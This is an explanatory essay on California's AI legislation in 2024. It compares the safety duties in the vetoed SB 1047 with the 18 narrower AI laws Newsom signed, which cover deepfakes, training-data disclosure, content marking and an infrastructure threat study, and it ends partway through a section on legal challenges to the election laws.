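# Did the other AI bills Newsom signed in 2024 make up for his veto of SB 1047?

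## What Newsom and his office said when he vetoed SB 1047

On 29 September 2024, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. His office announced the same day, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), that he had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous 30 days. Supporters took these bills as proof that he was willing to regulate AI, while critics answered that they did not address the risks SB 1047 was meant to reduce. Newsom claimed less for the bills he signed than many accounts suggest.

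### What SB 1047 would have required

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually identify such models by the computing power or money used to train them. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, used both in SB 1047, which he introduced in February 2024. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The bill also applied to anyone who adapted a covered model by further training (fine-tuning) that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

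The duties were all meant to prevent what the bill called "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. The definition included other harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Critical harm is roughly what people in the debate mean by catastrophic risk. Many of the bills Newsom signed dealt with a very different problem, deepfakes (image, audio or video that AI has made or altered so that it passes as real).

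Before training a model, a developer covered by SB 1047 would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill also went well beyond planning and disclosure by prohibiting the release of a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

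From 1 January 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, and they would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. The attorney general could have sued for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The bill would have protected employees and contractors from retaliation if they took safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations that updated the thresholds.

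Earlier versions of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), an entry in the news organization's database of state bills, included a Frontier Model Division inside state government and a certificate of compliance that developers would have signed under penalty of perjury. The final text had neither. *California Blinks*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, added that Wiener had cut a power for the attorney general to sue over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED that the bill had been "watered down" and that its value was mainly symbolic. On that view, the veto took away less than the bill's early reputation would suggest, although the bill that reached the governor still included the audits, the incident reports and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

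### How the bill passed, and how a veto works

The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32–1 in May 2024. After amendments in August, the Assembly passed it 48–16, and the Senate accepted the amended version 30–9 on 29 August. (An early entry in *Comments* (2024), from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, lists the August Senate vote as 29–9.) The Legislature presented the bill to the governor on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

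A California governor can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. For bills passed at the end of a two-year session, Article IV of the constitution, in Justia's *California Constitution*, sets a deadline of 30 September, after which any bill the governor has not returned becomes law. SB 1047 would have become law if Newsom had done nothing for about one more day. The constitution also requires the governor to return a vetoed bill with his objections, which is why there is a veto message. It lets him strike individual items only from spending bills, so Newsom could not have kept the whistleblower protections, for example, and rejected the rest.

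The California Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. CalMatters (2024) reported that it last did so in 1979, and that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed with more than two-thirds in both houses, enough to override him if the same members had voted the same way again. SB 1047 had less support than most of the vetoed bills. It won 48 votes in the Assembly, where an override takes 54. The Legislature did not override the veto, so the AI laws from the 2024 session were the bills Newsom had signed.

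### What the two documents contain

Newsom described those bills in two texts of the same date, a press release from his office and the formal veto message to the Senate. Later reports often conflate the two.

The figure of 17 comes from the press release, which opens with a sentence about both a series of new AI initiatives and the veto. In the next sentence, the Office of the Governor of California wrote that Newsom had signed 17 bills on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) in 30 days, and called them "the most comprehensive legislative package in the nation on this emerging industry". The office never explicitly said that these bills made up for the veto, though a reader could easily infer it from seeing the two together. Further down, it quoted Newsom promising to "work toward a solution" on potentially catastrophic risks, and said he would work with the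 Legislature on the matter in the next session. Newsom would have had little reason to promise that if he thought the signed bills had already dealt with those risks.

The office's description of the package as the most comprehensive is defensible if it refers to the number of topics covered. It is a poor description of a collection of separate statutes if "comprehensive" means one set of rules for AI in general. MultiState, a newsletter that tracks state legislation, agreed in *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* that California led the country in the number of its AI laws, but pointed out that it still had no broad law on automated decision-making like the one Colorado had passed that year. KQED similarly contrasted the comprehensive laws of Colorado and the European Union with California's "discrete bills addressing specific issues".

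The veto message is more modest. Newsom (2024) argued there that regulation must rest on evidence, and gave two examples of expert work on AI risk, the guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was then preparing and his own administration's studies of threats to infrastructure. He then wrote that endeavors like these had led to the "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks posed by AI" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He presented the bills as examples of the approach he preferred, and did not suggest anywhere in the message that they would do what SB 1047 was meant to do.

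Some news outlets kept the two texts separate. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) described the message as pointing to "several other bills" on specific known risks, without giving a number. KQED was less careful. It correctly reported at first that the message mentioned "more than a dozen" bills, but later said Newsom had signed 17, "as he noted in his veto message". *A delicate balance*, by the law firm Linklaters, contrasted "17 other AI bills" with the veto in a sentence about the 30 September deadline, which makes the signings look like part of the same decision, although Newsom had signed most of the bills earlier.

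### Seventeen, eighteen or nineteen

The office's release gives the total as 17 but ends with a list of 18 bills. The office marked 14 of these as previously signed. The other four are AB 1831 and SB 1381, both on AI-generated child sexual abuse material; AB 2876, on AI literacy in schools; and SB 896, on the state's own use and study of generative AI. (AB and SB stand for Assembly Bill and Senate Bill.) The release explicitly gives the day of signing only for SB 896, which was signed on the day of the veto.

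Even the release's list of 18 omits AB 2905, which requires robocalls to disclose an AI-generated voice. LegiScan's *CA AB2905* (2024) shows that Newsom signed it on 20 September, nine days before the release and within the 30 days it covered.

Most lawyers and trackers who made their own lists also counted 18 bills, but they didn't all include the same ones. The law firms ArentFox Schiff, in the National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law* (2024), and Foley & Lardner included the robocall law and left out SB 1381. MultiState included both the robocall law and SB 1381 but left out AB 1008, which confirms that California's privacy statute covers personal information held in AI systems. MultiState's text also adds 13 bills to 7 and gets 18, and some of its bill numbers are clearly mistakes. All four lists share the other 16 bills.

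| List | AB 1008 (privacy) | SB 1381 (child abuse material) | AB 2905 (robocalls) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Governor of California | yes | yes | no | 18, given as 17 |
| National Law Review | yes | no | yes | 18 |
| Foley & Lardner | yes | no | yes | 18 |
| MultiState | no | yes | yes | 18 |

Together, the lists contain 19 bills. None of these sources explains why the office gave the figure as 17. Lawyers came to use 18 most often, and Loeb & Loeb's *California Enacts 18 New AI Laws* (2024) still used that figure in December.

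The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gave a much smaller number in *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law*, reporting that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 but signed "three other laws" on the development and deployment of AI tools. The firm was counting the bills it had picked out in an earlier post: one on disclosing training data, one on identifying AI-generated content, and one on contracts for digital replicas, meaning computer-made copies of a real person's voice or likeness. Its count was 3 rather than 18 because it selected the laws that mattered most to the AI companies it advises, while the governor's office counted the whole package.

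Newsom's approval rate for AI bills is unclear because sources disagree on how many reached him. Foley & Lardner counted 38, which would mean he signed about half, while MultiState counted about two dozen, which would mean he signed most. The governor's office mentioned only the SB 1047 veto in its release. MultiState listed four more vetoes, two on government use of AI and two on autonomous vehicles. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, complained that Newsom had "advertised" the 17 signings in a way that would make an uninformed reader think "the future is safe".

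### Two readings of the tally

Neither document contains the word "offset" or any equivalent, and neither do the public statements around the veto, so "offset" and "make up for" are other people's paraphrases of what Newsom said. The closest statement from a spokesperson concerns vetoes in general. Izzy Gardon, speaking for the governor, told CalMatters that Newsom's decisions on legislation are "made solely on the merits of each bill", which, taken at face value, rules out trading one bill against another. Newsom himself came somewhat closer at a technology conference earlier in September, in remarks that Foley & Lardner quoted. Asking which AI risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, he said: "I can't solve for everything. What can we solve for?" He was describing priorities, with SB 1047 and the other bills competing for the same attention, and did not say that the others would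 do instead.

The paraphrase can mean two different things. The weaker reading is that the signed bills show Newsom does not oppose regulating AI. KQED understood the veto message this way, writing that he had "made it clear that he's not averse to regulating AI companies". A few signed laws that put real obligations on AI companies would be enough to establish this, whatever their subject and whether the total is 17 or 19.

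On the strong reading, the signed bills make up for the specific protections the veto blocked: tests for critical harm, a shutdown capability, yearly audits, and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. To support that reading, someone would have to find those protections, or similar ones against the same dangers, among the bills Newsom signed. The number of bills doesn't show whether they include such protections. The governor's office listed AB 1831 and SB 1381 as two bills, though it described them in identical words, while SB 1047 would have counted as one despite containing all of those protections.

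## What each side says the signed bills prove

Newsom defended his record with a view about where AI rules should apply. Use-based regulation covers what people do with an AI system, such as making election advertisements or medical decisions, while model-based regulation binds a model's developer regardless of how others later use the model. SB 1047 was model-based, and most of the bills Newsom signed dealt with particular uses. If rules on uses can control the dangers of AI, the signed bills were a start and SB 1047 took the wrong approach. If they cannot, signing more bills of that kind would have done little about catastrophic risk.

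### The governor's case

Newsom began the argument in his veto message by asking whether the law should look at a system's actual risks instead of the cost and computing power of its training. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law covering only the largest models could then give the public "a false sense of security".

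He then said the bill took no account of where and how a model was used, including whether it operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The bill would have applied its full standards to a very large model that only answers customers' questions, but not to a small one that helps run a power grid.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he was willing to act without Congress. But he wanted rules that drew on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how the abilities of AI systems are developing. In his account, the signed bills fitted this approach because they responded to current problems, which he listed as deepfakes, disruption at work, and threats to elections, online privacy and infrastructure.

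Newsom had made parts of this case on 17 September 2024 at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. Government Technology's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation* reports that he signed several bills on election deepfakes on stage, admitted that this was a bit of a "stunt", and called all the bills he signed that day "surgical". Newsom said that deepfake ads imitating Kamala Harris had prompted him to sign the election bills, so the harm they addressed was one of the "demonstrable" risks he contrasted with hypothetical ones. SB 1047 worried him because it might have a chilling effect on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. He also raised the economic stakes, saying "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect'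 of AI Bill* (2024).

In the same conversation, Newsom spoke of a responsibility to address the "more extreme concerns" about AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. The newspaper also asked his aides about the charge that he was too slow to regulate. Dee Dee Myers, who directed the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development, replied that she didn't think anyone else in the country would say California had failed to regulate.

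Myers has some support from the industry itself. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, Apple and Meta, told the Los Angeles Times that there had been "plenty of issues" on which technology companies wished Newsom had gone the other way. His group had opposed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children on social media, but Newsom signed it in 2024. NetChoice, another trade group, had sued to block a children's privacy law he signed in 2022. Neither law is on the governor's September 2024 list of AI bills, but both are better evidence of his willingness to defy the industry than several bills on that list.

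Others cited the signed bills directly. In *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), Newsom spokesman Bob Salladay rejected a "friend-or-enemy framing" of the governor's relations with the industry and pointed to the laws on political deepfakes and performers' likenesses. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also drew attention to these laws after the veto, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Salladay's argument supports the weaker reading of the tally, that Newsom does not oppose regulating AI. It does not bear on whether those laws would prevent a catastrophe.

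### Is size a poor guide to danger?

Recent evidence supported Newsom on this point. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, explained this evidence on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024). In mid-September OpenAI had released its o1 models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models gained ability from computing power used while they run, but SB 1047 measured only the computing power used in training. Ball said they were the most capable models on the market by benchmark scores, yet did not appear to reach the bill's threshold.

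Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 overlooked small models does not easily explain his veto. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who hosted the podcast, found the veto message "extremely puzzling" because the complaint was, if anything, a reason to regulate more of them, which would put a heavier burden on the innovation Newsom wanted to protect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the message line by line in his newsletter thezvi, did not believe that lower thresholds would have made Newsom more likely to sign. He also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asked whether a single person in California believed this was the real reason. Piper thought there were other, reasonable arguments against the bill, but she rejected this one because sparing cheaper models keeps the field open to startups. She expected Newsom to veto a more comprehensive bill too.

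Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his as the bill moved through the Legislature, which gives the doubters some support. If the gap in coverage had been the main obstacle, Newsom could have asked for an amendment. The gap was real, since the bill's cost threshold would have exempted a cheap but dangerous model.

Mowshowitz looked for anyone who thought Newsom's explanation was sincere and found only Ball, who thought part of it was. Ball believed Newsom's statement that he meant to regulate AI further. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball cited the 17 signed bills to counter the impression on social media that the governor had given up on regulation. Ball considered SB 1047 too sweeping and thought Newsom was wise to veto it, but he was uneasy about what would come next.

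### Rules on uses against rules on models

Mowshowitz's main objection was that rules on how AI is used cannot prevent the kind of harm SB 1047 was about. Once a general-purpose model is available, people will use it for whatever it is good for, and the developer of an open-source model cannot stop them. Hostile governments and terrorist groups will not obey rules about permitted uses, and neither would a model that acts on its own, which Mowshowitz also feared. Anyone who wants to intervene reliably must therefore do so before release, and only the developer is in a position to do that.

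He also thought Newsom had misdescribed the bill. He argued that SB 1047 placed no restrictions on basic functions because it dealt only with whether a model was safe to release, and that rules written for each function are the ones that burden ordinary uses.

The argument is hard to answer for deliberate mass harm. Using a biological weapon is already a serious crime, and a law against using AI to make one would deter few people who aren't already deterred. The argument is much less persuasive when the user is a known business with something to lose. A health insurer that lets software deny claims can be fined or sued, and its regulator does not need to know how much computing power went into the software. Rozenshtein had situations like this in mind when he said he saw no alternative to regulating each use of AI separately. He gave the example of lawyers, who must already check that the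 cases they cite exist, whether or not an AI system supplied them.

Ball worried about the burden of compliance. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that an executive order Newsom issued in 2023 requires companies bidding for state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI, which he compared to filing paperwork every time one wants to do something new with a computer. He thought limiting such rules to "high-stakes" uses would not help much because officials define the category so broadly. For example, the official definition of "critical infrastructure" includes casinos and ballparks. Mowshowitz agreed and added that small companies and academics, whom SB 1047 had exempted, would probably suffer most.

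But Ball did not object to every law about a particular harm. On the Lawfare podcast, he distinguished use-based rules, written in advance for each industry, from what he called conduct-based rules, which fill gaps in existing law that experience has revealed. His example of a conduct-based rule was a narrow statute against malicious deepfakes, and several of the bills Newsom signed look much like it. Ball's warning therefore applies less to those bills than to the broader program he saw in the veto message.

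### Evidence and the chilling effect

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, backed Newsom's demand for evidence. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she said an AI risk framework should be based on "empirical data and fit for purpose". Unlike Newsom, she also thought the matter belonged to the federal government. In Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called any suggestion that his bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and pointed to the leading researchers behind it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, supported the bill.

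The support of eminent scientists does not show that anyone knew which safety measures work. In a letter to Newsom of 21 August, Anthropic (2024), the company that makes the Claude models, conceded that methods of reducing the risk often resembled research problems more than established practice. It also expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years, and concluded that the law should be adaptable. One way to make it adaptable was to require a safety process without prescribing its contents, which SB 1047 roughly did by requiring developers to write and publish their own safety protocols. Newsom himself wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", which Mowshowitz found hard to reconcile with vetoing a bill whose main effect would have been to require them.

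The fear for open-source AI was better founded. A representative of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that the bill would probably have shut out companies, academics and nonprofits that build on open models. On the podcast, Ball acknowledged that the drafters had relaxed the shutdown requirement for open models, but he still could not see how the bill would have allowed open versions of systems much more capable than those of 2024.

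Mowshowitz tried to use share prices to test the chilling effect. On the day of the Dreamforce remarks, the odds of the bill becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on Polymarket, a prediction market. The shares of the big AI companies hardly moved that day or on the first trading day after the veto. He argued that a real threat to AI development would have shown up in the share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry. The share prices are evidence against a large effect on the industry as a whole, but they provide little evidence about the startups and researchers Newsom had mentioned, who rely on free models.

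### The case against the tally

Two of the signed bills listed by the Office of the Governor of California bind AI developers directly. AB 2013 makes them publish information about their training data, and SB 942 makes them mark AI-generated content and offer tools to detect it. Taken literally, then, Wiener went too far when he complained that, after the veto, companies building extremely powerful technology faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". But he seems to have meant restrictions that would stop a company from building or releasing a dangerous model, and neither bill does that.

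The bill's sponsors responded similarly. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said it showed the power of an industry that wanted to preserve "a hands-off regulatory environment", a description Myers would have disputed. Neither they nor Wiener mentioned the signed bills in their statements that day, so none of them explicitly said that those bills did not address frontier risk.

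Mowshowitz reviewed the governor's list of signed bills and called most of it a "grab bag" of AI labels and measures on deepfakes and replicas. AB 2013 interested him most, but he noted that its disclosures come when a system is released, by which time a dangerous model would typically have done most of its damage. His bluntest statement was about use-based regulation in general, which he said does "essentially nothing" about existential risk.

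He and others also objected that a count of bills doesn't show how much each one does. Of the bills on the governor's list, one defines AI in state law, one sets up a working group on AI in schools, and one has a commission consider AI literacy in the curriculum. A count gives each of these the same weight as a law with penalties. Mowshowitz called the signed bills "far less impactful" than SB 1047, but he noted that many were stricter in one respect, because they simply ordered people to do something or prevent it, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care.

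Even praise for California's AI legislation shows the weakness of counting bills. Before the veto, Gerard de Graaf, who headed the European Union's office in San Francisco, told CalMatters that the state had become a world leader in AI regulation that year. In the spring he had named three bills that together would achieve most of what the EU's AI Act sets out to do: SB 1047, AB 2930 on discrimination by AI systems, and AB 3211 on labeling AI-generated content. None of them became law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the other two failed in the Legislature.

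The failure of AB 2930 is especially relevant to Newsom's argument because the bill would have regulated the critical decision-making that he faulted SB 1047 for ignoring. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had lobbied for the bill, said its failure was one reason for the "gaping holes" that remained in California's rules. Newsom was not responsible for that failure, but it meant that the kind of regulation he preferred had gaps that year, even leaving aside catastrophic risk.

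### The vetoes left out of the count

Justin Kloczko made a different complaint in Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It*. He wrote that Newsom had publicized the bills he signed in a press release that didn't mention four other technology bills he had vetoed.

Two of them concerned self-driving vehicles. AB 3061 would have had the state publish data on collisions and on when a vehicle's automated driving disengaged. AB 2286 would have required a human safety driver in heavy autonomous trucks. Newsom said he had offered amendments to the truck bill without success. He also cited draft rules from the Department of Motor Vehicles, which Kloczko considered weaker.

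The other two bills were about personal data. AB 1949 would have required businesses to get consent before selling or sharing a minor's data, from a parent if the child was under 13 and from the teenager otherwise. AB 3048 would have required web browsers to offer a single setting that tells every site not to sell or share the user's data. Newsom objected that most browsers already had such an option or could add one with a plug-in. Kloczko replied that Chrome, Safari and Edge, which together had nearly 90 percent of the market, offered no such setting, and that the state's privacy agency had co-sponsored the bill.

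None of these four bills is mainly about generative AI, so leaving them out of a press release on that subject was defensible. But they do affect what the signed bills show about Newsom, because TechNet, a lobbying group whose members include Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon, opposed all four as well as SB 1047, and he vetoed all five. SB 976 shows that he did not always side with the industry, but Kloczko had grounds for saying that a list of signings alone gives a flattering picture.

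Kloczko wrongly included Anthropic among the companies that opposed SB 1047 and lobbied Newsom's office to kill it. In its August letter, Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain and still had concerns about the audits and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. Kloczko's mistake may have come from the company's position several weeks earlier, "support if amended", which Ball described as California's polite way of saying "oppose". The sponsors' *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed the bill was "good on balance", but left out its doubts. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* is closer to the letter in saying that Anthropic "cautiously supported" the bill.

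### Where the two sides part

We can't tell from public statements why Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but two narrower disagreements can be checked. The first is about his promise to return to the subject. He asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help develop "workable guardrails". Fortune (2024) reported that Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI startup that had raised $230 million, and Kloczko took her role as a sign of deference to the industry. Wiener said he looked forward to working with the group. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier models that drew on the report he had called for, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Whether that kept the promise depends on how much of SB 1047's protection SB 53 restored.

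The second disagreement is over whether any law signed in September 2024 addresses the risks of frontier models. The trade publication CMSWire thought one came close, and called its risk assessment (apparently the one in SB 896) comparable to that in SB 1047. Mowshowitz saw little among the same bills that would help with catastrophic risk. The answer depends largely on who has to carry out the assessment under SB 896, and whether a bad result would oblige a developer to do anything.

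## What the signed laws require and whether any covers frontier-model risk

SB 896 has a state office assess the risk, but it does not require developers to do anything if the result is bad. None of the other 17 laws on the governor's list requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or to hold back a release. The laws do impose other obligations, some of them on AI developers, although a federal court has since struck down part of the package.

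### The 18 laws

The Office of the Governor of California and the National Law Review summarize the main duties as follows.

| Subject | Law | Who must comply | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | AB 2355 | Political committees | Say so when an ad contains images, audio or video that AI generated or substantially altered |
| | AB 2655 | Online platforms with at least a million California users | Remove or label deceptive election content that someone reports, during set periods around an election |
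| | AB 2839 | Anyone who distributes election material | Not knowingly distribute deceptive AI-made or altered material in the 120 days before an election |
| Digital replicas | AB 1836 | Anyone who makes or distributes a replica of a dead personality | Get consent first, or pay damages of at least $10,000 |
| | AB 2602 | Anyone who contracts for a performer's replica | Describe the intended uses if the performer has no lawyer or union, or the clause is unenforceable |
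| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | AB 1831 and SB 1381 | Everyone | Obey existing child pornography laws, which now extend to AI-made and altered material |
| | SB 926 | Everyone | Not create and distribute realistic sexual images of an identifiable person that cause serious distress |
| | SB 981 | Social media platforms | Let users report sexual deepfakes of themselves, and remove them |
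| Disclosure by AI developers | AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI | Publish a summary of their training data |
| | SB 942 | Developers of widely used generative AI | Mark AI-made content and offer a free detection tool |
| Health care | AB 3030 | Health care providers | Tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their clinical information |
| | SB 1120 | Health plans and insurers | Base AI-assisted coverage decisions on the patient's own case, and leave medical decisions to clinicians |
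| Education | AB 2876 | State curriculum commission | Consider adding AI literacy to the curriculum |
| | SB 1288 | State school superintendent | Convene a working group and issue guidance on AI in schools |
| Privacy and definitions | AB 1008 | Businesses under the state's privacy act | Treat personal information in AI systems like any other personal information |
| | AB 2885 | No one directly | (Defines "artificial intelligence" for state law) |
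| State government and infrastructure | SB 896 | State agencies | Analyze AI threats to infrastructure, and disclose when AI writes the state's messages to the public |

Most of these laws apply to people who use AI or spread what it produces. AB 1008 can affect developers that hold personal information, but only AB 2013 and SB 942 apply specifically to AI developers. Those two laws are model-based, so Newsom was evidently willing to sign model-based rules when they required only disclosure and marking. But neither law applies specifically to frontier models. AB 2013 has no size threshold, and SB 942's original threshold was based on the number of users, so it would not have covered a highly capable model with a small audience.

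### AB 2013: what developers must say about training data

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers of generative AI systems for public use to post documentation about their training data on their websites before making a system available to Californians, even for free. AB 2013 applies the same rule to anyone who materially changes what such a system does or how well it performs. The first deadline was 1 January 2026, and the law applies to systems released since the start of 2022. It exempts systems that serve only to protect security and integrity or to operate aircraft, and defense systems available only to a federal entity.

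The documentation must cover 12 topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, in ranges if necessary, and their types
- whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
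- when the data were collected, and when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning artificial data with some of the statistical characteristics of real data.

None of these topics concerns what a system can do. The question about cleaning comes closest to safety, because a developer can try to keep a model from learning something dangerous by removing it from the training data. A company that filtered out papers on making pathogens more transmissible, for example, would have to say that it had modified the data and why, but a company that filtered out nothing could also comply by saying so.

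The statute also defines training to include testing, so a developer would seem to have to describe a set of questions it used to test a model's skill at cyberattacks. It would not have to disclose the model's answers.

Users may still find the disclosures valuable. Perkins Coie's legal guide, *AB 2013*, quotes a statement that the information would help them compare competing systems and guard against a system's shortcomings. How much they learn depends on how specific the summaries are. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that OpenAI's summary grouped its data into broad categories such as public material, data from partnerships and information from users. The newsletter also noted that AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. The state would likely enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and its Justice Department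 has asked for money to monitor compliance.

### SB 942: marking and detecting AI-made content

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, is meant to help people tell whether an image, video or sound recording came from an AI system. As Newsom signed it, the law applied to publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes three main duties. Developers had to provide a free tool that checks whether their own system created or altered a piece of content, and offer users a visible label. They also had to embed a hidden mark with the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible.

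A developer that licensed its system to another company had to include a contract term requiring that company to keep the marking function. If the developer learned that the licensee had disabled the function, it had 72 hours to end the license, according to the National Law Review.

These obligations require substantial engineering, and they could make some kinds of fraud and political deception easier to expose. But they do very little about the harms SB 1047 targeted. SB 942 covers images, video and audio, while instructions for building a weapon are usually text and cyberattack tools are code. Even a perfect mark would identify the source of dangerous content only after a model had produced it.

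### SB 896: a study of catastrophic threats

Of the signed laws, SB 896 is the strongest evidence against the criticism that the package ignored catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 896* (2024) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyze threats that the use of generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, "including those that could lead to mass casualty events". The office must give its analysis to the governor and send a high-level summary to the Legislature every year. The Legislature's findings cite bioterrorism and cyberattacks as reasons for "proactive guardrails".

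All the duties in SB 896 fall on the state. Besides the emergency office's risk analysis, the Department of Technology must keep a report on generative AI up to date, and agencies must consider where they could use the technology. When AI communicates with people about services and benefits, agencies must include a disclaimer and a way to reach a human employee. The law does not require developers to test a model, share its results or give officials access. The emergency office may recommend "further private actions", but companies don't have to follow its recommendations. The office has considerable discretion over the analysis itself, because it must perform it only "as appropriate".

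Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 896 Signing Message* that the state's emergency office had been working with frontier-model companies on risks to energy infrastructure, and had brought power providers together to share information about threats. He directed the office to do the same assessment for water systems and then for communications. This work had begun under his executive order of September 2023, so SB 896 mostly gave it a firmer legal basis. That has some value, because a later governor can withdraw an executive order but cannot repeal a statute.

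The study could also help in ways SB 1047 would not have. It can cover threats from small models, foreign models and models already in circulation, and a utility that learns of a weakness can fix it no matter which model an attacker uses. Newsom can therefore fairly say that he signed a law on catastrophic risk. CMSWire's comparison with the assessment in SB 1047 is much weaker. SB 1047 would have required a company to examine its own model before release and act on the result, whereas SB 896 requires officials to study threats in general and write a report.

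### Example: a model that could help attack a power grid

Suppose a company uses $150 million of computing power to train a model large enough for SB 1047 to cover. The model is good at finding weaknesses in power-grid control systems and writing code that exploits them. A serious attack of that kind would have counted as a critical harm under the bill.

SB 1047 would have required the company to have security measures, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol in place before it began training the model. Before release, the company would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such an attack. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk remained unreasonable after the company added safeguards.

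The company would have made that judgment itself, since SB 1047 did not require a state agency to approve a release. If it had released the model unlawfully and an attack followed, the attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation. These limits would have weakened the bill's protection of the public, but the company would at least have had to look for the danger and would have been liable for ignoring it.

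Now suppose that only the laws Newsom signed in September 2024 apply, and that all are fully in force. AB 2013 requires the company to publish a summary of the model's training data, which might mention technical manuals without revealing that the model had learned to attack the equipment they describe. If the model makes images, video or audio and has enough users, SB 942 requires the company to mark that content, but not the attack code. Under SB 896, the emergency office might warn utilities about AI-assisted attacks in general. The office might never hear about this model, because the company has no duty to report it.

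The company could therefore find the danger in its own tests, keep the results secret and release the model without breaking any of the 18 laws. Criminal law would still apply to the attacker, and the victims might be able to sue the company for negligence, but both were already true before Newsom signed these laws.

Newsom faulted SB 1047 for missing small models in high-risk settings, but the package does no better on them. None of the 18 laws sets safety rules for a utility that lets a small AI system run part of its grid, though SB 896 might lead to a study of that danger too. The clearest example of a law that makes businesses change how they use AI in important decisions is SB 1120, which applies to health insurers. The package has no equivalent for power companies.

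### What has become of the laws

The election laws fared worst. Newsom signed AB 2839 on 17 September 2024, and it took effect immediately. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, sued the same day. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, federal judge John Mendez blocked enforcement on 2 October, three days after the governor's office listed the law in its press release.

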